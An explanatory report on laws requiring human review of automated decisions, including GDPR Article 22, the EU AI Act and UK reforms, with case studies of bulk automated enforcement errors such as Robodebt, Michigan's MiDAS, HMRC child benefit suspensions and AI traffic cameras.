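Its best-known successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The text, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EU data protection authorities read this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects.

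The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may rely on an automated decision alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including face templates used to identify people.

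Article 22 binds companies and most public bodies. It can cover a shop's ban or a benefit office's cut, but not a police investigation.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. No human reviewed the deactivations, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), so the regulator did not have to decide how much review would have been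 enough. Uber has appealed.

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive sets a separate rule for police and prosecutors. Under their own laws, member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Such decisions are allowed only if EU or national law authorises them with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The national laws had to apply from 6 May 2018, according to the directive's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

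Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exception for contracts or consent, presumably because few suspects could freely refuse the police. But its exception for decisions authorised by law could be wide. A parliament might allow automated penalties for a whole class of offences, provided that people could ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

### When does a score become the decision?

Organisations could try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another company's employee act on it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

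A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain their score, and it gave only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in Rijo's words. According to the German court's account of the facts, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was poor.

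The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because the agency had calculated it.

The ruling sets no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score plainly meets the test, while a bank that looks at their payslips and refuses 55 of every 100 probably doesn't.

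The same reasoning might apply to a company that supplies facial recognition alerts to shops. If guards eject nearly everyone the system flags, a court could treat the alert as the decision, even though a guard spoke to the customer. The SCHUFA court did not go that far. Its ruling also doesn't directly cover police, although the directive that applies to them uses very similar words.

People can contest a score only if they know how the company reached it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in another case, C-203/22, that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

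### The ruling on airline passengers

The Court of Justice gave more detailed instructions for human review in June 2022, in a case about airline passengers (C-817/19). Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to a national unit. The unit's software compares the records with police databases and with criteria for identifying people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect.

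The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, in which human review showed that at least five out of six people the software identified were false positives. The software's positive predictive value was therefore at most about 17 per cent.

The directive requires a person to review each match individually, by non-automated means, and forbids authorities to take an adverse decision on the automated result alone. The court explained what this involves:

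- National law must give reviewers clear and precise rules.
- Reviewers need objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for checking that the process does not discriminate.
- The unit must document the review.
- Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the police should give preference to the reviewer's result.

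The court also ruled out machine learning that could change the assessment criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that a reviewer who can't find out why a program flagged a traveller can't properly check the match.

Face recognition has a similar problem, since it is hard to explain why two templates received a score of 58. But someone reviewing a face match can at least compare two pictures, while someone reviewing passenger data may have only a booking and a list of criteria. The passenger data reviewer therefore has a greater need to know which criteria the booking met.

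### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules for face recognition and other systems that identify people at a distance. Article 5 bans police from using them live in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life
- finding suspects or offenders in listed serious crimes, such as murder and rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

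A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. The police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. Even then, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

Under these rules, the police could not normally set up a camera van to look for Daniel Reeve, who missed a court date in the invented example. A British watchlist with thousands of people wanted for lesser offences would also be unlawful in the EU. The ban does not cover shops, which must follow the GDPR instead.

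Under the two-person rule in Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification from one of these systems unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule covers live systems and searches of old footage, but not systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. If lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistake could lead to arrest or removal from the country.

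The word "separately" doesn't clearly stop the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer. Under the Act's introductory text, recording both checks automatically in the system's log could be enough. A log can record that two people pressed a button at different times, but it can't confirm that either looked at the footage.

Article 26(10) covers later searches of recordings. The police need approval from a judge or another authority, within 48 hours at the latest, to search for someone already suspected or convicted of an offence. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exception would probably cover a search for an unknown burglar's face, which is how many of the known wrongful arrests began. But whether or not a search needs approval, the article forbids untargeted searches and any decision with an adverse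 legal effect based solely on the result.

The two-person rule and the rules on later searches don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment published on EUR-Lex as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Law enforcement systems were due to fall under the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
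|---|---|
| Article 5, limits on live use by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14(5), the two-person rule | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(10), limits on later searches | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk rules for older systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last row could matter most to the police. High-risk systems in use before the rules begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030 in any case. A force that buys face search software in 2026 and leaves it largely unchanged could use it for almost four years without having to follow the two-person rule. National laws under Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive apply in the meantime.

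### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new articles, which came into force on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026).

The new articles are part of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR. They let organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone if they provide four safeguards: telling people about the decision, letting them respond, providing human intervention if they want it and letting them contest the result. The ICO has described the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft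 automated decision making guidance*.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to the change in evidence to Parliament, saying it would remove the existing right for every decision that doesn't use especially sensitive data. Under the old rule, an organisation generally had to involve a person before it acted. Now someone who doesn't open the letter about a decision may never get a human review.

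Decisions that use sensitive data, including face templates, must still involve a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An organisation also can't let a machine make a significant decision if its legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a category that includes detecting crime. A shop that banned people because software had flagged their gestures might break this second rule even if it never identified a face.

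The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) separately restricts automated decisions by British police. Before February 2026, police could not take any significant decision by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it, as the older guidance in the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* explains. The ban now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometric data that identifies someone, so it applies to decisions based on a face match but usually not to those based on a number plate alert. It also has a further exception for explicit consent.

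The police must normally provide the same four safeguards for any significant decision that a machine makes alone. They can omit the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid harming an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable". A later review may be acceptable for a decision that officers can easily reverse, but it would not have spared Denise Green from being held at gunpoint over a misread number plate.

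Arrest law in Britain separately requires an officer making an arrest without a warrant to personally suspect the person, on reasonable grounds. A machine's output can contribute to those grounds, but it can't replace the officer's own suspicion.

### The planned face recognition law

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law on police face recognition to replace what it called a "patchwork" of requirements. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the law will also cover similar technologies and other public bodies. The law will create an independent oversight body to take over the work of several existing ones.

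In extreme cases, this body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. The Home Office also promises independent testing for bias, a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses. Police could use live face recognition only where they believe wanted people might be present. This would rule out some speculative scanning, but it is much looser than the EU's list of permitted purposes.

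The announcement does not say how an officer should check a match. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, as saying he has "no doubt" the technology will make people safer with "a real police officer making the final decision". Evidence on how often reviewers accept false matches suggests that an officer's involvement is not enough to justify that confidence.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, how businesses would be made to comply, and whether the new body would have enough money. The law is to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government has not yet put before Parliament.

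The government also consulted on software that recognises clothing, belongings and vehicles. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, argues that these tools should never be the sole basis for intervention, but also opposes a ban on face recognition. Many people own the same jacket, so even software that recognises it perfectly may lead police to the wrong person.

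### Canada, California and the AI developers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement as the possible harm rises. It's a government policy that binds federal departments when they make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. A department rates its system from level I, for brief effects that are easy to reverse, to level IV, for permanent ones. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive doesn't govern ordinary police arrests.

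California's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, so they probably do not cover a shop's decision to ban a customer.

Some AI developers restrict these uses by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from identifying people in real time in public places for law enforcement, and from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including law enforcement and migration. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 barred using its models to track people by face recognition without their consent.

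These terms matter most for newer systems that use a language model to describe video. They don't bind a face recognition company that uses only its own software. A developer can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, but a person wrongly flagged usually can't enforce a contract between two companies.

### What stops a quick click from counting?

Suppose a reviewer presses "confirm" two seconds after each alert appears. The laws differ in how clearly they rule this out.

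| Rule | What the person must do or have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with EU guidance | Carry out more than a "token" review, with the authority and ability to change the decision | No clear line between a token review and a real one |
| Passenger data ruling | Review each match against objective criteria and document the review | Covers only airline passenger data |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent, trained people must separately verify the match | A log may be enough proof, and the law can exempt police |
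| UK law, with ICO draft guidance | Review each decision with training, discretion and power to change it | The guidance is a draft and does not cover police |
| California's rules | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision | Covers only some business decisions |

EU and British guidance has long told reviewers not to "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) notes. This is best read as requiring reviewers to consider each case, not to disagree often.

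The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets more specific requirements for the reviewer, who must take account of the data behind the decision, understand the system's limits, and carry out the review before the decision affects the person. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. A spot check isn't enough, because an agency that issues 10,000 penalties and checks 200 has still made 9,800 solely automated decisions.

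The ICO's draft counts fines and penalties as significant decisions, but it also says a system may not be making a decision if it only applies a rule a person has already set. Its example is a shop's payment system that rejects certain types of card. A benefit office might use this to argue that a program that cuts payments whenever two income records differ by £500 makes no decision. The argument seems weak, since the program would be using a claimant's personal records to reduce their income, but the final guidance could usefully rule it out.

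The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the guidance excludes police work. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

British ministers could change the test for meaningful human involvement before courts have had much chance to interpret it. With Parliament's approval, they can make regulations stating whether a particular kind of review, such as a two-second approval, meets the test, for police as well as for other organisations.

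Judges can test a claim of human review, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in April 2023 in a case about several drivers whom Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had been involved, but the court found their part little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge, and the drivers had had no chance to speak to them. An organisation that wants to rely on human review should therefore be able to prove what its reviewers did.

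With good records, a regulator could find many rushed reviews by comparing the time a reviewer spent on each alert with the length of the footage. But all of these standards cover how reviewers work rather than how often they are right.

The AI Act bans adverse decisions based solely on a system's output. This ban could protect people from a careful reviewer's mistakes, but only if courts refuse to count a photo line-up built around the match as further evidence.

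## Why is automated enforcement in bulk restricted?

Few laws explicitly forbid bulk enforcement, which means taking enforcement action against many people based on one automated process, without anyone examining each case. Most laws limit it indirectly, through conditions that are hard to meet in bulk. European bans on solely automated decisions require a person to take part in each decision. American police need specific grounds to suspect each person they stop. Agencies that want to cut a benefit or impose a penalty usually have to notify the person and consider a reply. An agency with enough staff to meet these conditions in every case could lawfully act against 100,000 people in a month.

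A US rule on voter rolls comes closest to explicitly banning automated enforcement in bulk, because it forbids states from "systematically" removing voters shortly before a federal election.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agency compares two databases and sends 100,000 penalty notices, of which 98 per cent are correct. The other 2,000 accuse people who did nothing wrong. If one in ten of those people appeals successfully, the agency cancels 200 of the wrong notices and the other 1,800 stand.

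| Share of notices that are correct | People wrongly accused | Errors corrected on appeal | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Officials who decide cases by hand might also be wrong 2 per cent of the time, but a program can send 100,000 notices before anyone complains about the first mistakes. A clerk who decided 20 cases a day would need about 20 years to send that many, and complaints would arrive long before the clerk finished.

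Errors made by hand also tend to have many different causes, while a program with a faulty rule makes the same mistake about everyone in the same position. If the rule mishandles the records of people who work irregular hours, many of them will face false accusations at once, and hardly anyone else will.

The agency may not notice its errors, because its own figures understate them. In the example, it cancels 200 of 100,000 notices, or 0.2 per cent, which is a tenth of the true error rate. Appeals can also overwhelm the people who hear them. If 5 per cent of those rightly accused appeal, the agency will receive 4,900 unfounded appeals along with the 200 valid ones. At two hours each, these would take about six people a year to hear, and an innocent person may wait months for a decision.

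### When a correct match proves nothing

An agency can draw the wrong conclusion from comparing two databases even when both are accurate. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared people's yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported while claiming benefits, and demanded repayment when the two did not seem to match.

The fault was a method called income averaging. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in all, then stop work and claim a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each fortnight she claimed for. The resulting debt is false even though every figure in both databases is correct.

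The method assumed that people on benefits had stable earnings all year. An expert who examined it for the royal commission, Australia's public inquiry into the scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy that this was unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Payslips would have shown when people earned the money, but officials left the people accused to find them. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator, the scheme looked for overpayments going back to 2010–11, so some people had to account for wages from at least five years earlier.

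Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Others challenged their debts, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging. But a successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the scheme continued to use averaging for everyone else.

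The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

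US immigration authorities made a similar mistake in spring 2025. They ran the names of almost 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, a police database that includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged.

Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, described the process at the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The search produced over 16,000 hits. Staff cut these to about 6,400 and sent them to the State Department. The State Department revoked about 3,000 visas and asked Homeland Security to terminate students' records in SEVIS, the federal database that tracks whether foreign students comply with the terms of their stay. Watson emailed one list of 735 names at 4.58 p.m. on 1 April. The State Department replied at 3.35 p.m. the next day, and 15 minutes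 later a Homeland Security manager ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone on the list.

The government later found that its identity matching had confused only 23 of the 6,400 students, about 0.4 per cent, with someone else. The mistake was to treat a hit as proof that a student had broken the rules. Akshar Patel was on the list because of a reckless driving case that was dismissed. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy was on it because of a shoplifting charge that the government's own spreadsheet recorded as "DISMISSED". Under the regulations, a student loses their status over a crime only if a court convicts them of a violent offence that can carry more than a year in prison.

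Watson testified that staff had reviewed the hits case by case. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* notes that it remains unclear whether this review spared anyone. Either the reviewers did not read the entries closely or they applied the wrong test, and closer reading would have helped only with the first problem.

Students also had trouble finding out what they had supposedly done. The official reason given to Bushireddy's university was "identified in criminal records check and/or has had their VISA revoked". She had to guess which record the government meant, and nobody had given her a chance to reply before the termination.

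In March 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the plaintiff in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*. Her opinion cites testimony that the government terminated about 5,500 records in the first months of 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. She held that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for government action without a reasonable explanation, and did not need to decide whether the lack of notice was also unconstitutional.

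By then the government had restored the records, after judges across the country intervened. In one of those cases, a nationwide injunction also stops officials from reversing the restorations without a court's approval, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. The State Department apparently did not restore the revoked visas. Students who had them can stay and study, but if they go home, they need a new visa to come back.

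Watson told the court that a termination was "a red flag" to check whether a student was still complying. Judge Ana Reyes replied that the government could have written to the universities and asked them to check. Asking the universities would have treated the hit as a lead.

### Stopping the money before asking

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. In August 2025 it began a large search for claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office checked claimants against airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more.

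*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains why these records were weak evidence. The records showed who intended to fly, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland often came back through Ireland and across the land border, where no airline recorded them.

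HMRC knew that the travel records could not prove where anyone lived. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped anyone still working in the UK. Those staff weren't available for the main rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It considered the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. It then suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. For trips to most European countries, claimants got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

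| Outcome by April 2026 | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC found them ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| HMRC confirmed they were eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| HMRC restored payments after a payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Undecided | 628 | 3% |

HMRC therefore stopped payments to about three eligible families for every two ineligible ones it found. Both counts are inexact. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have accepted some who had moved abroad. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply. In January 2026 about 5,600 claimants had not replied and HMRC presumed they had left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). (The National Audit Office later counted fewer eligible claimants than that headline gives.) Some of those who didn't reply may have missed the letter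 because they had moved within the UK or were in hospital.

The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had made the check first and it had removed the same 5,327 people, 18,467 suspensions would have remained, and nearly half of them would still have affected eligible families. Those families lost money because HMRC suspended payments before asking any questions.

Asking first would have cost little. At 2026–27 rates, a month's child benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two. Paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered later. HMRC estimated that the rollout would save £60 million.

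The speed of the rollout made the problem worse. HMRC realised around mid-October that something was wrong, yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its busiest week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month, brought back a simpler payroll check and apologised. By the end of December it had settled 93 per cent of the eligible cases, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting.

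HMRC has pointed to few complaints and small compensation payments as evidence about claimants' experience. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. But it had handled more than 22,500 phone calls, and a parent who has spent weeks getting £27 a week restored may not want to start another claim.

HMRC says that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. If so, a ban on solely automated decisions might not have helped these families. A rule requiring notice before suspension would have helped, and HMRC adopted one when it restarted the checks in March 2026. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before their payments stop. HMRC also looks at payroll records first, includes ferry and train journeys, and began with 50 new cases a week.

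### Accusations that nobody contests

In October 2013 Michigan let a program called MiDAS decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It compared claimants' records with information from employers and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. The state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the program's conclusions and that the program had automatically added large penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

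Estimates of the error rate vary because they count different cases. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged an error rate of 93 per cent for findings that nobody had reviewed. By then the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings (over 40 per cent) were false, and it was still checking. David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, expected the number of reversals to pass 35,000.

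The state auditor's figure of 92 per cent comes from appeals, where only 8 per cent of fraud findings were upheld. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so this doesn't show that 92 per cent of all the findings were wrong. Even the lowest figure is far worse than the 2 per cent in the worked example.

Many people never had a fair chance to appeal. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency failed to properly notify people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). MiDAS also re-examined claims going back to 2007, so someone who had since found a job and moved house might learn about the accusation only when the state took money from their wages.

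Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to people whose property it had seized. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) called this fair compensation. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. About 40,000 people had been accused, but the lawyers' list of people eligible for payment had only about 8,100 names, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That averages about $2,500 each before legal fees.

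Michigan may have wanted such a system because it needed money. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis (University of Michigan, 2024). An agency short of money has much more reason to welcome a program that finds debts than to check whether the debts are real.

### The 90-day rule for voter rolls

Unlike a wrongly suspended benefit, which can be paid back, a vote missed on election day can't be cast later. US federal law therefore requires states to finish any programme meant to "systematically remove the names of ineligible voters" at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election.

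The Eleventh Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, interpreted this rule in *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State*. In 2012 Florida searched its voter rolls for noncitizens, first using driver records and then using SAVE, a Homeland Security database of immigration records. Kenneth Detzner, Florida's secretary of state, went ahead with the second search even though the general election was less than 90 days away, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion.

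The court ruled that the search broke the law. The search counted as systematic because Florida had used a "mass computerized data-matching process" and then posted notices to the people it found, according to FindLaw's *Statute Says*. Detzner argued that the rule did not protect noncitizens because they had never been validly registered. The judges answered that Congress had listed the rule's exceptions, and removing noncitizens was not among them.

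The court, quoted by Courthouse News, explained the timing by saying that the risk of disfranchising eligible voters is greatest just before an election. A voter removed by mistake in March has until November to discover it, find a passport and register again, while one removed in October may discover it at the polling station. The court stressed that states could still investigate a particular person and remove them on "individualized information", even in the last 90 days before an election.

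The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, rejects this reading and argues that the 90-day limit does not apply to removing noncitizens. The US Supreme Court let Virginia continue similar removals shortly before the 2024 election but gave no reasons. The Heritage Foundation's argument is weaker because matching also flags citizens, so a state cannot know whom it is removing until someone has looked at each case.

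In October 2025 Jane Nelson, the Texas secretary of state, announced that a SAVE check of more than 18 million registered voters had found 2,724 possible noncitizens, about one in 6,600. Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the 97 voters flagged there had already given the state proof of citizenship. If the county had cancelled every flagged registration, it would have removed about 24 people who had already proved their citizenship. One county is too small a sample to give an error rate for Texas.

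These errors are also likely to fall on immigrants who have become citizens, because old driver or immigration records may still list them as noncitizens. People born in the United States usually have no records that list them that way.

### The case for acting in bulk

Bulk matching can find problems that officials would otherwise miss for years. HMRC might have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a parent who moved abroad could go on receiving child benefit the whole time. HMRC estimated total fraud and error in child benefit at £270 million in 2024–25. It forecast that the travel data would save £366 million over five years. It also forecast that this and some smaller checks would return about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

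HMRC made that forecast from the pilot and has yet to update it. It also leaves out the time and money that eligible families lost. But the alternatives have drawbacks. For example, asking all 6.9 million families to prove their eligibility regularly would burden nearly 300 times as many people as the first rollout did.

Supporters can also argue that bulk enforcement is fairer. A program applies the same test to everyone in the database, whereas an officer may let off a friend or pick on someone of another race. Enforcement that relies on tip-offs mainly reaches people with hostile neighbours. If people expect to be caught when they break a rule, fewer may break it, and the penalties can be lower.

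But the same test can affect people very differently, as it did when HMRC relied on flight records in Northern Ireland. Somebody also has to choose the test. At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the payroll check, and no senior official was responsible for approving the change. Automation had shifted discretion from the people handling individual cases to the people at the workshop, whose single decision affected thousands of families.

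One advantage of a shared fault is that an agency can correct it for everyone at once. HMRC restored 5,327 payments by mid-November by running the payroll check it had left out. Hundreds of misjudgements by different officers would be much harder to find. But the agency has to be willing to look, and Australia kept using income averaging for years after tribunals had rejected it.

### What better accuracy would fix

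More accurate systems would answer some of the objections to bulk enforcement but not others.

| Objection | Would better accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|
| Errors grow with the number of notices | Largely, although 99.9% accuracy still means 100 errors in 100,000 notices |
| Appeals overwhelm the agency | Partly, because people who are rightly accused also appeal |
| One fault hits a whole group | Only if the agency tests the system on that group, since a good average can hide the fault |
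| A correct match does not prove a breach | No, if accuracy means better matching, because the agency needs different evidence |
| The accused have to prove their innocence | No, although fewer innocent people would have to do it |
| Many people never contest an error | No |
| Nobody can explain a particular case | No |

Higher accuracy could even make things harder for the people who are still wrongly accused, because reviewers tend to miss rare errors. The accused person may have no evidence except a payslip from five years ago.

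## When is it acceptable to act with little or no human review?

In two cases, people widely accept acting on an alert without checking it carefully first. One is traffic fines, which agencies issue from camera evidence after a brief check or none. A wrong fine usually does little harm, and the agency can refund it. The other is a possible gunman. Staff respond before anyone has confirmed the alarm, because people could die if they waited.

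### Why legislatures accept camera fines

A speed camera comes close to proving a whole case. Technicians can test its measurements against a known speed, and the offence consists of little more than exceeding the limit. The camera also stores a picture of the car and its plate, which the owner or a court can examine later.

A traffic camera's picture may not show who was driving. Many American laws avoid this problem by fining the owner, whoever was driving, as with a parking ticket. This is unfair to an owner who lent the car to someone else, and it would be hard to defend if the penalty were a criminal record. British law instead requires the owner to name the driver, because speeding puts penalty points on the driver's licence.

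Legislatures also keep many of these fines low. The legislation that broadened New York's authority to enforce bus lanes by camera also cut the base fine from $115 to $50, according to the City of New York's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement*. The fine rises with each further offence within 12 months, up to $250 for the fifth and later offences.

The last safeguard is the right to contest the fine, which most helps people who have their own evidence. *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* (Silva, 2026) describes a couple who say their dashcam video shows them turning into a garage, not parking in a bus lane. A driver without a dashcam would have only the enforcement camera's footage as evidence.

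### Speed is measured, but a phone has to be recognised

Software has to judge from a picture whether a driver is holding a phone, because no instrument measures this. A hand near the ear might hold a phone, a wallet or nothing, and a seat belt may be invisible against a dark shirt. Queensland, in Australia, has used cameras from the firm Acusensus to look for illegal phone use and unworn seat belts since July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

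The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | – |
| Possible offences checked by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Possible offences checked by two people at the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

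The first row doesn't count vehicles, because the software can assess one picture twice, once for a phone and once for a seat belt.

The vendor's staff passed on only about one in 20 of the possible offences they checked. If Queensland had fined drivers on the software's alerts alone, it would have sent about 24 notices for every one it issued. The software was still useful because it removed 98.7 per cent of the work. The auditors explain that the large number of human checks lets staff test more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves.

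In Queensland, the software decides without human review when it finds no offence. A mistake there lets an offender go unpunished, but it doesn't lead to a fine for an innocent driver. Queensland therefore uses the least human review where an error does the least harm to the driver, and three people check a case before a fine is issued.

The figures don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. The transport department compares the software's results with human assessments every week, but this measures how often they agree, and the software and a human assessor could both mistake the same wallet for a phone. The auditors also found that the department had not completed a full ethical risk assessment of the system.

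At a hearing on the audit, the state MP Mark Boothman called transport legislation "very black and white" and suggested that this made an AI system's job easier, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing—Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2* (2025). That is true of a speed limit, but although a rule against holding a phone is also simple, someone still has to decide whether the object is a phone.

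### New York's wrong bus lane tickets

New York's transit agency, the MTA, mounts cameras from Hayden AI on its buses. On two routes, the cameras wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of the drivers had parked legally in spaces that interrupt the bus lane, and were ticketed because nobody had programmed the system to allow for those spaces. The other tickets went out during a 60-day warning period, when no one was supposed to be fined.

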